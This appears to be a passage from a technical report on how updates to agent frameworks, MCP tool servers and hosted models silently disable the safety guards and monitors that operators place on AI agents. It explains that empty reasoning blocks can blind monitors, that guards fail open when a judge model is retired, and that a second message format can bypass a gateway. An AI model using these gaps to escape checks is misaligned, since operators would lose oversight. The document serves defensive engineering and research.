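Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, examined 22,205 Java libraries in a July 2011 copy of Maven's main registry. They used the program Clirr to compare each release with the one before it. They counted a change as breaking if it would stop an already compiled program from linking to the library, for example because a method was missing or returned a different type.

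The study found at least one breaking change in 30.0% of releases. Breaking changes were about as common in minor releases as in major ones, although Semantic Versioning allows them only in major releases. Many of the developers weren't trying to follow this convention, because it dates only from about 2010.

Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues repeated the study in *Breaking Bad?* (2021) with a more accurate tool and data up to 2018. They kept only libraries that at least one outside project used, which left 119,879 upgrades. They then randomly sampled projects and checked whether each would break if it moved to the next release of a library it used.

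| Type of upgrade | Releases with a breaking change, data to 2011 | Releases with a breaking change, data to 2018 | Projects that would break, data to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 35.8% | 61.8% | 11.7% |
| Minor | 35.7% | 37.9% | 7.8% |
| Patch | 23.8% | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| Version below 1.0.0 | Not counted separately | 26.7% | 16.8% |
| All | 30.0% | 22.0% | 7.9% |

The last column supports the skeptics. Most breaking changes affected parts of a library that no project in the data used. Developers also became more careful over time, with the share of minor and patch releases containing a breaking change falling from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

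Raemaekers and colleagues had concluded that breaking changes significantly affected the projects using a library. They measured the impact by inserting each change into the old version of the library and counting the resulting compilation errors. Ochoa and colleagues think this approach exaggerates the impact, since a developer can rarely remove one method without changing others. When they applied their own approach to the 2011 data, 9.5% of projects would have broken, so the newer data doesn't explain the low figure.

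Projects broke most often when they upgraded a library still below version 1.0.0, a stage at which developers don't promise compatibility between versions. The Claude Agent SDK was at that stage when version 0.1.0 stopped loading hooks from settings files.

Both studies also counted only changes that prevent linking. Neither tool detects a change in what a method does if its name and types stay the same, so Raemaekers and colleagues call their figure an underestimate. The studies would not have counted a Java equivalent of Claude Code's hyphen change.

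Ochoa and colleagues also describe a library that broke a project by adding a method. Version 3.1.0 of the library, which is for Java web servers, added `changeSessionId` to an interface, a list of methods that other code must supply. A class in the Spring framework supplied only the methods on the old list, so it lacked a required method under the new version. Java's compiler reports this kind of gap. Many guards attach to agent frameworks in a similar way, as code that the framework calls at certain events. But if the framework adds a new event for a new kind of action, a guard written for the old events usually keeps running without an error and never checks the new action.

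### npm packages broken by their dependencies

In *I depended on you and you broke me*, Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023) ran the tests of real projects rather than comparing interfaces. They chose 384 npm packages at random from about 410,000 that had tests and a public code repository. They installed each release in which a dependency had changed, 3,230 in all, and ran its tests.

Of these releases, 1,276 failed, and the researchers examined each failure by hand. A change in a dependency caused 450 failures (13.9% of the releases tested), affecting 45 of the 384 packages (11.7%). Many of the other failures had nothing to do with updates. The package's own code caused 479, and 261 releases relied on an outside service or package that no longer existed.

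The 450 failures came from 64 separate cases, since one bad change can break many releases of the same package. Minor and patch releases each introduced 28 of the cases, so 87.5% came from updates that should have been safe under Semantic Versioning. In 57.8% of cases the change came from a transitive dependency, and 21.9% of cases were not documented in a changelog, issue report or pull request.

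Venturini and colleagues' method probably raised the share of failures that came from transitive dependencies. They set each direct dependency to the version that npm would have installed when the package came out, but they deleted the lockfiles, so npm could install newer versions of the transitive dependencies. For example, one package failed to install in April 2020 because of two changes made almost three years apart. In November 2015, a transitive dependency changed the type of object that one of its functions returned, and nothing broke. In August 2018, another dependency began checking that type more strictly. The 13.9% therefore includes some releases that worked when they came out and broke later. It is a poor estimate of the risk of a single update, but it does reflect a risk that operators face if they pin only direct dependencies.

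The most common cause, in 25 of the 64 cases, was a change to a feature, such as a new default value. For example, when a reply had no body, `request`, a library for web requests, began setting the body to an empty string instead of leaving it undefined. A guard that blocks replies with an undefined body, on the assumption that something went wrong in transit, would let these replies through after the update.

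The study also supports the view that this is ordinary maintenance. The developers who caused the breakage fixed half of the cases, in a median of seven days. When developers of the affected packages had to repair the problem themselves, the median was 134 days. But Venturini and colleagues counted a case only if an installation or a test failed, so developers had an error message to start from, which a silent failure doesn't provide.

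### Changes in behavior

Updates that change how software behaves seem to be common. According to *Who Broke Me?* (2026), Kong and colleagues found that 68.1% of the changes that npm maintainers had marked as breaking were changes in behaviour. Ochoa and colleagues report that Mostafa and colleagues found a behavioural incompatibility in 76.5% of the Java releases they examined.

Far fewer of these changes cause a visible failure. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes an analysis of 30,548 dependencies in 8,086 Maven packages, in which only 2.30% of upgrades made a project's tests fail.

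*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that behavioural changes in Maven show up as exceptions and failed assertions, with test errors making up about 59%. A test error normally means that the program stopped with an exception, which a user would probably have noticed without a test. The rest were presumably failed assertions, where the code ran to the end and a test found a wrong result. Without that assertion, the update would have broken the project silently.

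The review also covers a kind of change that raises no exception. Data scientists often call a function without setting all its options and rely on the defaults. When a library changes a default, the same program can train a slightly different model and report different results. The review describes these effects as silent and gives a figure of 35% for Scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library in Python. Some of the new results may have been better, so this figure isn't a rate of harm. It shows that silent changes can reach a large share of a library's users, at least when many people call the function whose default changed.

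Claude Code's hook matching and the Agent SDK's `settingSources` option are more like those defaults than like a method that nobody calls, because every operator who uses hooks depends on how the product matches and loads them. This weakens the argument that few changes affect any given user, though a vendor may be more careful with a feature that many customers use.

### Why the estimates differ so much

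These percentages run from about 2% to 76% because they measure different things. Some count changes developers make, others changes that reach a project using the library, and others changes that make a test fail. The table adds a study described in *Breaking-Good* (2024), which examined 18,415 Maven packages.

| What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Java releases that changed behavior incompatibly (Mostafa and colleagues) | 76.5% |
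| Java releases with a change that prevents linking (Ochoa and colleagues) | 22.0% |
| Java updates with breaking changes that affected the project (*Breaking-Good*) | 11.58% |
| Java projects that would break at the next release (Ochoa and colleagues) | 7.9% |
| npm package releases that failed because of a dependency (Venturini and colleagues) | 13.9% |
| Java upgrades after which a project's tests failed (*An Overview and Catalogue*) | 2.30% |

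The number of breakages counted for the hyphen change in Claude Code would depend on the method of study. A researcher who read the release notes would count one behavioural change. A researcher who inspected operators' settings would count only the operators whose matcher named a hyphenated server without the extra characters at the end. A researcher who ran the operators' own tests would count fewer, because only some of those operators would have written a test that tried the forbidden search. A tool that compared function names and types would miss the change entirely.

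Operators of a safety layer need to know how many changes reach a guard without making any test fail. None of these studies measured that. Subtracting 2.30% from 76.5% doesn't give the number either, because the published figures don't separate breakage that the tests missed from changes to features that the tested projects never used. Changes to unused features probably account for most of the gap, but some of it is missed breakage, since even good test suites miss many planted faults.

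The older research supports the skeptics' claim that a typical update to a typical library breaks only a small share of the projects that use it. It doesn't settle their other claim, that most of this breakage produces an error, because nearly all of these studies relied on a compiler, a linker or a failing test to detect it.

### What developers of agents report

There is less research on agent frameworks, and most of it counts complaints. For *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), Wang, Xu and colleagues collected 1,575 agent projects from GitHub and 8,710 discussions among their developers, up to July 2025. GPT-4 summarized each discussion in a sentence, and the researchers sorted the summaries by type of problem, checking 500 of them by hand. They concluded that 23.53% of technical obstacles were directly related to versions. This figure is approximate,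 because the paper elsewhere gives the share as over 25% and in another place describes a share of projects instead of obstacles.

The examples are mostly of visible failures. LangChain's move to a new major version of Pydantic, a library that checks the structure of data, caused widespread build failures. CrewAI's strict version pins on Pydantic and LiteLLM often made it hard to combine with other frameworks, a common need given that 96% of the most popular projects in the sample used at least two agent frameworks.

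AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents that talk to each other, changed most drastically. Between versions 0.2 and 0.4, its developers replaced the architecture with an incompatible one and changed the format for defining tools. Wang and colleagues report that the rewrite split AutoGen's community and led to several competing packages on PyPI. A developer who moved to 0.4 had to rewrite much of an agent, and would have had to reattach any guards. A developer who gets the agent working again could easily forget to check that its guards still block anything, even though the rewrite itself is hard to miss.

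The share of complaints that involve versions doesn't measure how often updates fail. If every other kind of problem disappeared, versions would account for 100% of the remaining complaints, even if updates failed no more often than before. To calculate a failure rate, Wang and colleagues would have needed to know how many updates the developers installed, including those that went well and nobody discussed.

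A later study, *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026), examined bug reports instead of discussions. It covered 5,669 reports filed between January 2023 and March 2026 for AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT. Five experienced engineers labeled each report with a main cause and a main symptom. To compare the agent frameworks with deep-learning frameworks, which researchers use to train neural networks, the study used 250 reports from each agent framework except MetaGPT, which had too few.

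Only 5.5% of the sampled reports described a crash, compared with 51.4% for deep-learning frameworks. In 76.0%, the framework kept running but did the wrong thing, such as returning an incorrect result or no result, compared with 24.3% for deep-learning frameworks. This is the best available evidence against assuming that faults in agent software will be obvious. In another 3.7%, the framework accepted an input or a setting and then ignored it without an error, which seems similar to a disconnected hook.

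Incompatible changes to a framework's interface caused 12.0% of the sampled bugs, compared with 2.9% in deep-learning frameworks. The share of bugs that come from updates that fail quietly may well be lower than the roughly 9% obtained by multiplying 12.0% by 76.0%, because interface changes may cause crashes more often than other causes do.

Zhu and colleagues warn that their figures aren't failure rates either, and that faults that are hard to diagnose may be missing. Somebody had to notice each bug to report it, and a guard that has stopped working is harder to notice than a wrong answer. The researchers also left out security advisories that didn't describe an actual faulty run, so a report that a guard could fail would be excluded if nobody had yet seen it fail.

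Telemetry faults, one of the study's categories, made up 3.8% of the sampled bugs. By the study's definition, these faults interrupted the agent's main work, so they were not silent failures of monitoring. In one case, a monitoring component rejected a network certificate and stopped the run.

*LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a tool that searches for silent faults in LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. It generates valid but unusual inputs and checks whether the results match the documented behavior. The tool found 40 previously unknown bugs, of which the frameworks' developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Existing testing tools found none of these bugs, partly because a wrong result in these frameworks often raises no exception.

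One of the generated tests gives a LangChain parser a reply containing calls to different tools and checks that the parser returns the first call to a particular tool. If a parser returned nothing because another tool's call came first, a guard that used it to look for `delete_file` would miss the deletion and fail to block it. Long and colleagues didn't study updates, so some of these bugs may be as old as the features they affect. Their results show that bugs that raise no error can persist in widely used frameworks, but not how often new releases introduce them.

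### Release pace and accumulated risk

Even a small risk per update can matter if updates are frequent. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists seven release dates in the twelve days from October 30 to November 10, 2026. The entries for six of those dates each include at least one change to permissions, hooks or logs. The only change listed for the other date, November 10, concerned a faster mode on Google's cloud service.

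Many of the changes made a guard stronger. On November 9, for instance, Claude Code began applying the path checks it used for `cp` to `/bin/cp`, which is the same program called by its full path. Other changes could break tools that operators had built. On November 4, Anthropic added a field to the log lines of a program that starts sessions on a company's own machines. A script that searched those lines for `retryable=true:`, with the colon, would no longer find anything, because the new field came before the colon. Anthropic told operators to update such scripts, but if an operator missed the notice, any alert that relied on the script would have stopped working.

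Suppose each update has a probability *p* of silently disabling a particular guard, and that the updates are independent of one another. The probability that at least one of *n* updates disables it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.5%, this comes to 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, over 200 updates. At the pace of those twelve days, Claude Code would reach 200 release dates in a little over eleven months. The 0.5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

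| Assumed chance per update | Chance of at least one silent failure in 200 updates |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 63% |
| 2% | 98% |

None of the published figures rules out the first row or the last, so people can cite the same studies in support of either.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because some guards are more fragile than others. A guard that depends on undocumented details will probably break repeatedly, while a simple one survives for years. Suppose half of all guards have a 1% chance of failing at each update and the other half never fail. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen guard fails at least once in 200 updates falls from 63% to 43%. For each fragile guard, the chance is 87%. An operator could therefore gain more from finding and simplifying the fragile guards than from giving every guard equal attention.

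Installing updates in batches doesn't reduce the risk much. If an operator installs only every twentieth release, each upgrade includes twenty releases' changes and has a 9.5% chance of disabling the guard. Over ten such upgrades, the total chance is again 63%. The operator avoids only faults that the vendor introduces and repairs between two upgrades.

Running a known-bad test after every update wouldn't lower the 63% either, but it would shorten each failure.

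### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could measure *p* directly by testing a fixed set of guards on a framework's past releases. They might take 100 consecutive releases of one coding agent and write 20 typical guards for the oldest, including hooks that match tools by name, conditions on file paths, output guardrails and log alerts. Each guard would have a known-bad test and a matching test of a permitted action. The researchers would first confirm that every guard works on the oldest release, so that they don't count a guard that never worked as a regression.

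They would then install each later release in turn and run all the tests, leaving the guards and their settings unchanged and using a lockfile to hold everything else on the machine fixed. For every guard that stopped working, they would record whether the software gave an error or a warning, and whether the release notes mentioned the change. They would repair the guard before moving on, so that they could count later failures too. From these records they could calculate the number of failures per guard and per release, and the share that were silent.

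The experiment needn't be very large to be useful. Twenty guards and 100 releases make 2,000 combinations. If the true rate of silent failure were 0.5%, the researchers should find about ten. If they found none, they could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 0.15%, which would put the chance of at least one silent failure over 200 updates below about 26%. The real uncertainty would be greater because guards that rely on the same matching rule would tend to fail together, so the results wouldn't be independent. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing several frameworks and choosing guards that attach in different ways.

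Much of the material for the experiment already exists. Open-source frameworks keep their old releases available, and vendors document dozens of hook settings that researchers could copy. Coding agents could write and run most of the tests. The experiment would replace the invented 0.5% with a measured number for everything an operator installs, but it would miss changes in remote tool servers, which don't arrive as replayable releases.

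## What a deployment cannot freeze: remote tool servers and hosted models

A lockfile fixes the package versions on an operator's own machines. Most agents also depend on models, and often on tool servers, that other companies run, and freezing the deployment does little to stop those from changing. The table sorts an agent's software by who decides when it changes.

| Component | Who decides when it changes | Can the operator keep the old version? |
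|---|---|---|
| Local package, such as an agent framework | The operator | Yes, with a lockfile |
| Product that updates itself, such as a coding agent | The vendor, unless the operator turns updates off | Yes, but not the vendor's services behind it |
| Remote tool server | Whoever runs the server | No |
| Hosted model | The company that offers it | Only until the company retires it |

Self-updating products most affect people who rely on default settings. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, users who had never chosen an effort level, which controls how much work the model puts into a response, moved to a new default automatically. Vendors can also struggle to trace the effects of their own changes. Anthropic reports that it took over a week to find the cause of a Claude Code fault that had passed code reviews and several kinds of test. An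 unrelated change to how the product displayed the model's reasoning hid the fault in most command-line sessions.

A service that relays requests between an application and a model can also make changes. OpenRouter, which relays requests to many companies' models, ignored the `reasoning.effort` setting on recent Claude models until June 22, 2026, and has applied it since (OpenRouter, 2026). An application that had sent the setting for months could have started behaving differently that day, although neither its operator nor Anthropic had changed anything.

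### Tool servers that change under the same name

The official MCP registry is a public list where anyone can publish a tool server under a name. In August 2026, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers on it for *Same Name, Different Server*. Of these, 8,900 had more than one published version, and Kraishan compared each version with the next.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
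|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or web addresses | 51.1% |
| A silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed | 40.6% |
| A rewritten description | 36.4% |
| A move to a different host | 4.2% (370 servers) |

A host is the machine name in a web address. If a server moves from `tools.example.com` to `tools.example.net`, a client that looks up the server's name again will send its requests, and possibly its passwords, to the new address, and MCP doesn't notify the client of the change. Most of the 370 moves were probably routine, and Kraishan doesn't claim that any were malicious, but a client can't tell a routine move from a takeover.

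The registry doesn't record the part of a server that matters most to a guard, its tool definitions. A definition gives a tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_records",
  "description": "Delete the records with these IDs.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "ids": { "type": "array" } }
  }
}
```

Suppose an operator's hook refuses any call to this tool with more than ten IDs. The server's owner then adds an argument, `filter`, which makes the tool delete every record that meets a condition. A call with no IDs and a broad filter could now empty the database, and the hook would approve it. The registry entry could look the same before and after the change, because none of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contains a tool definition.

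Tool lists may grow over time. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days up to July 28, 2026. The descriptions of 861 servers stated a tool count, which rose 248 times and fell 17 times. One server's count went from 8 to 27 in a day. A rule that blocks a few tools by name wouldn't cover the new ones.

### How worrying the census is

The 40.6% figure sounds worse than it is. Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the servers in that group had rewritten one. As Bharti points out, the registry limits these descriptions to 100 characters, so many of the changes may be only a reworded sentence. The model also doesn't normally use this text to choose tools, because each tool has its own description, which the client gets from the server.

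The census percentages also leave out the 12,743 servers with only one version, which couldn't have changed by this measure. Including them lowers the share of servers that changed anything to 21% and the share that moved host to 1.7%. Bharti similarly found little change over a shorter period. Three quarters of servers didn't change their registry entry, and in a typical 30 days 11.9% changed something in it and 3.3% changed the description.

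In Bharti's data, about 1.47% of servers changed their entries on a typical day. If we assume each day's changes fell on servers at random, we would expect 36% of servers to change within 30 days, three times the measured share. That estimate is too high because the busiest 5% of servers made 61% of the changes. An operator's risk therefore depends a lot on which servers the agent uses.

Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. If, for example, 8% of servers without silent changes had such a finding, about 20% of those with silent changes would. This is only a correlation, and Kraishan guesses that carelessly run projects tend to have both problems. Also, only 56% of the scanner's findings in a hand-checked sample were real.

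The census's biggest gap on safety layers is that Kraishan didn't connect any, such as a hook or an allowlist, to these servers to test whether a change got past it. The census shows that a server's name is a poor guarantee of what the server does, but not how many guards have failed as a result.

### A long period with two message formats

Remote servers can also cause trouble by changing slowly. Wang and colleagues measured how many remote MCP endpoints still used only the old handshake. They contacted the same 1,000 randomly chosen endpoints on October 24 and November 24, 2026, sending each one a request in the old format and one in the new format, without logging in or calling any tools.

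| What the endpoint supported | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old format only | 499 | 400 |
| Both formats | 98 | 123 |
| New format only | 29 | 26 |
| Unknown, because it required a login, was unreachable or gave another response | 374 | 451 |

Among endpoints whose format the researchers could identify, the share with only the old format fell from 79.7% to 72.9%. Part of that drop came from an outage in November, when 46 old-format endpoints on one host became unreachable. Excluding that host's failed connections, the share fell from 78.1% to 72.9%.

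Progress is better measured by tracking the same endpoints over time. Of the 422 that showed support for only the old format in October and were still identifiable in November, 27 (6.4%) had added the new format. But 16 of those 27 were under one domain, so a single operator may have upgraded them together. Those 16 had also required a login for the new-format request in October, so they may have supported the format already. Excluding every endpoint that required a login for that request leaves 386, of which 10 (2.6%) had added the new format.

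If 6.4% of the remaining old-format endpoints upgraded each month, half would be converted in about ten months. At 2.6% a month, that would take more than two years. These estimates are rough because two measurements a month apart can't establish a trend, but a company whose agents use many outside servers will probably need both formats well into 2027.

A checker for such a company needs code for both formats, and the old format has several variants. In November, 103 endpoints used the March 2025 revision, which allowed batching, where several messages are sent as one list. If a developer has removed the checker's code for reading these lists, the checker could miss a forbidden call inside one.

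None of the 422 endpoints dropped the old format when it added the new one. Each upgraded server therefore accepts both, and requests in one format can bypass a gateway whose rules cover only the other. The operator should run the known-bad tests in both formats and record which one each connected server uses. An alert when a server adds a format would also be useful, because the part of the checker that handles that format may then be seeing real traffic for the first time.

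### Reasoning text that comes back empty

Many models write out their reasoning before they respond. A monitor can scan this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to delete backups to free up disk space.

Anthropic's models return their reasoning in `thinking` blocks. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list a `display` setting, added in March 2026, that lets developers omit the reasoning text so that responses start sooner. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Opus 4.7, released on April 16, omits this text by default. Opus 4.6 and earlier models return a summary of the reasoning by default.

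With Opus 4.6, a monitor might receive a block like this one, in which the reasoning is invented:

```json
{
  "type": "thinking",
  "thinking": "The disk is full. Deleting the backups would free the most space...",
  "signature": "WaUjzkyp..."
}
```

With Opus 4.7 and the same request, it receives this:

```json
{
  "type": "thinking",
  "thinking": "",
  "signature": "EosnCkYI..."
}
```

The request succeeds, the block is in its usual place and its `thinking` field still exists. Anthropic charges for the reasoning as before. The signature contains the full reasoning in encrypted form, so a monitor can't read it. If the monitor searches the `thinking` field for the word "backups", it finds no match and reports nothing.

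To get a summary again, the developer adds one setting to the request:

```python
thinking={"type": "adaptive", "display": "summarized"}
```

A developer's chance of noticing the change depended on how the old request set reasoning. If it already used `"adaptive"`, which lets the model decide how much to reason, the developer could switch to Opus 4.7 by changing only the model name, with no error. If it set a fixed reasoning budget, Opus 4.7 rejected the request. The natural fix was to switch to `"adaptive"`, which removed the error but left the reasoning text empty. Having just fixed the reasoning settings, the developer had little reason to look for another problem there.

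Any library between the application and the model has to support the setting too. On the day of the release, *llm-anthropic 0.25* (Willison, 2026), a plugin for the llm tool, added an option for the setting. The summary appeared only in JSON output and logs, so a monitor reading the tool's ordinary text output still wouldn't have received it.

Anthropic's default is reasonable for most applications, which never show the reasoning to anyone. But even the restored summary gives a monitor less than it once had. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. A second model writes that summary, and no setting returns the original. If the summary leaves out a sentence about deleting backups, the monitor can't recover it. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in an ordinary response isn't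 a dependable workaround, because several newer models may refuse.

Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, always reasons, and it also leaves the reasoning text empty by default. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a further change that causes no error. The short notes that the model writes between tool calls used to arrive as ordinary text. They now arrive in `thinking` blocks, which are empty unless the developer changes the `display` setting. A monitor that read only these notes would lose its input too.

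The beta `display` value `"updates"` returns the notes but not the reasoning. An operator who chose it would see text in some `thinking` blocks and could easily conclude that the monitor was receiving everything.

Output guardrails can have a related problem. In its *migration guide* for Opus 5, Anthropic warns that code that treats the first block of a response as the reply will break, because the first block may now contain reasoning. This would normally cause an error, but a guardrail that substitutes an empty string when it finds no text would check the empty string and approve the response.

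Operators can detect hidden reasoning without understanding any of these settings. Since May 27, Anthropic has reported how many tokens (pieces of text) a model spent on reasoning. If that number is above zero and the text is empty, the monitor has lost its input:

```python
tokens = response.usage.output_tokens_details.thinking_tokens
text = "".join(b.thinking for b in response.content if b.type == "thinking")
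if tokens > 0 and not text:
    raise_alarm("The model reasoned, but the monitor received no text")
```

This check wouldn't detect the loss of the notes alone, or a summary that leaves something out. It also relies on Anthropic continuing to report the token count under the same name, so the monitor should raise an alarm if the count is missing.

### Changes to a service the operator already uses

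The empty reasoning text came with a new model, so an operator who stayed on Opus 4.6 still received the reasoning summary. Other changes reach operators even if they don't switch anything.

On September 24, 2026, Anthropic stopped including file names and document titles in the activity feed that companies use to audit their employees' use of Claude. The fields are now empty or missing. An alert that searched the feed for files with "payroll" in the name would stop firing. The change also applied to earlier activities, so testing the alert on August's records would also return no matches. Companies can still look up a name by its ID if their access key has the right permission.

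A setting with a date in its name can still change its behavior. Developers turn on some of Anthropic's test features by sending a header that contains a date. According to the release notes, one of these, `managed-agents-2026-04-01`, changed on July 22 how it lists an agent's stored memories. Among other changes, it began ignoring the requested sort order. A script that asked for the newest memories first and checked only the first page could have started checking the wrong ones. Anthropic had announced the change 20 days earlier.

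The text that an existing model produces can also change, evidently without a change to the model's name. On November 3, Anthropic announced that text from three models already in use, including Opus 4.7, carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it as AI-generated. There is no reason to think this affects a guard.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a hosted model has changed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse. Anthropic denied making changes to redirect computing resources to other projects. Users can't check for changes by inspecting the model, so they can only compare its responses to the same requests over time.

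Two accounts can even get different behavior from the same model. Some newer Claude models check whether anyone has edited the conversation before a block of reasoning. Anthropic applies this check to Opus 5.5 only for accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. If a gateway removes a customer's bank details from an earlier message, the next request in a new account may fail or lose some of the model's reasoning. An operator who tests the gateway in an older account but runs the agent in a new one would miss the problem.

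### Retired models

An operator can avoid a new model's defaults only until the provider shuts down the old one. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied what happens then by searching GitHub for code changes that moved projects off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main analysis covers 3,933 changes, corrected for false matches found when two people checked a sample by hand.

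An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. The median change was 39 days late. Longer notice went with fewer late moves:

| Notice | Share of moves after shutdown |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, mostly about 60 to 114 days | 89% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API, one year | 13% |

In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late move by about 60%. The Assistants API may inflate this estimate, because leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a name, which gave developers more reason to plan. In the hand-checked sample, 40% of late moves were repairs and most of the rest were planned changes or tidying up, so a late move doesn't always mean that something broke.

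Calling a retired model normally causes an error, but in 8% of the genuine moves in the sample, the failure was silent because the project's own code caught the error and returned something else. One application that identified dog breeds always returned "Golden Retriever".

The same thing could happen to a guard, though Kim didn't study guards. Some guards send each action to a hosted model to judge whether it looks safe. When the provider retires that model, every request fails. If the guard fails open, the agent continues unchecked. At the median delay, this would last more than five weeks.

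A rushed replacement is also risky. On September 30, Anthropic announced that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 on November 30 and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 doesn't return a summary of its reasoning by default, so an operator who followed the recommendation to fix an outage could have left a monitor without the summaries it reads. Only 4.5% of the code changes in Kim's data mentioned an evaluation or regression test.

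### What operators can do about it

When approving a tool server, the operator can save every tool definition with its hash. The client compares the hashes whenever it fetches the tool list, and refuses to use a tool whose definition has changed until someone has reviewed the change. This would catch the new `filter` argument on the deletion tool. Anthropic has offered part of this in beta since September 22. Its API can record a server's tool list in a response, and sending that record back pins the list for the next request. To catch changes between conversations, the operator still has to save the lists and compare them.

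Nobody appears to have measured how often tool definitions change, so it's hard to say how many reviews this would require. Registry descriptions change at about two per 1,000 servers a day, or one change every 25 days across 20 average servers. If definitions change about as often, one person could easily keep up. Differences between clients probably won't cause many false alarms. In November, Wang and colleagues requested tool lists twice from each of 108 endpoints, declaring different client features each time, and got the same tool names both times.

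A matching definition doesn't guarantee that the tool behaves the same way. A server's owner can rewrite the code behind `delete_records` so that it also deletes backups, without changing a word of the definition. Only limits at the database or a test of what the tool does would help.

Kraishan recommends that clients also remember the host a server used when they first connected, and warn the user if it changes. This takes little work and should rarely interrupt anyone. When Wang and colleagues checked their 1,000 endpoints against the registry a month later, only six had a different web address, and one of those differed by a single parameter. Remembering the host doesn't help if the first one was malicious, or if someone takes over a server without moving it.

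Kraishan also proposes that the registry treat a change of host as a breaking change that needs the user's consent again. This works when a person is at the keyboard, but an unattended agent has nobody to ask. Its operator has to decide in advance whether it should stop, and it probably should if the tool can delete or pay for things. People also tend to approve consent requests without reading them when they get too many. A short list of what has changed would help, as would waiting a few weeks before connecting to a new server. In a group of servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate of changes fell by about two thirds between the first week and the tenth.

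With hosted models, a dated name such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` prevents the company from switching the operator to a newer model, as it can under a general name. The company can still retire the dated model, and a few projects in Kim's sample broke because they had pinned a dated name without tracking its end date. Kim suggests an automated check that compares the model names in a project's code with the companies' published retirement dates and fails before the shutdown, so the operator can run the known-bad tests on the replacement while the old model still works. Sending requests through a gateway doesn't prevent late moves. Of the projects that already had a gateway, 70% moved late, compared with 72% of the others.

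Operators should also set a monitor's options explicitly, as they would for a sandbox. For example, a request that set `"display": "summarized"` on Opus 4.6 would still have returned a summary on Opus 4.7.

The most thorough remedy is for the operator to run the tool servers. If a server's code is public, the operator can build it into a container image, pin the version and update it on the same schedule as everything else. The agent's model can still be hosted elsewhere, because Anthropic has offered a preview of tunnels to MCP servers on private networks since May. But the operator then has to install security fixes, and some tools depend on a service the operator can't run. A payment company's MCP server, for example, is a thin layer over the company's own service. An operator who runs a copy of that layer controls the tool's name and arguments, but the payment company still decides what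 happens when the agent sends money.
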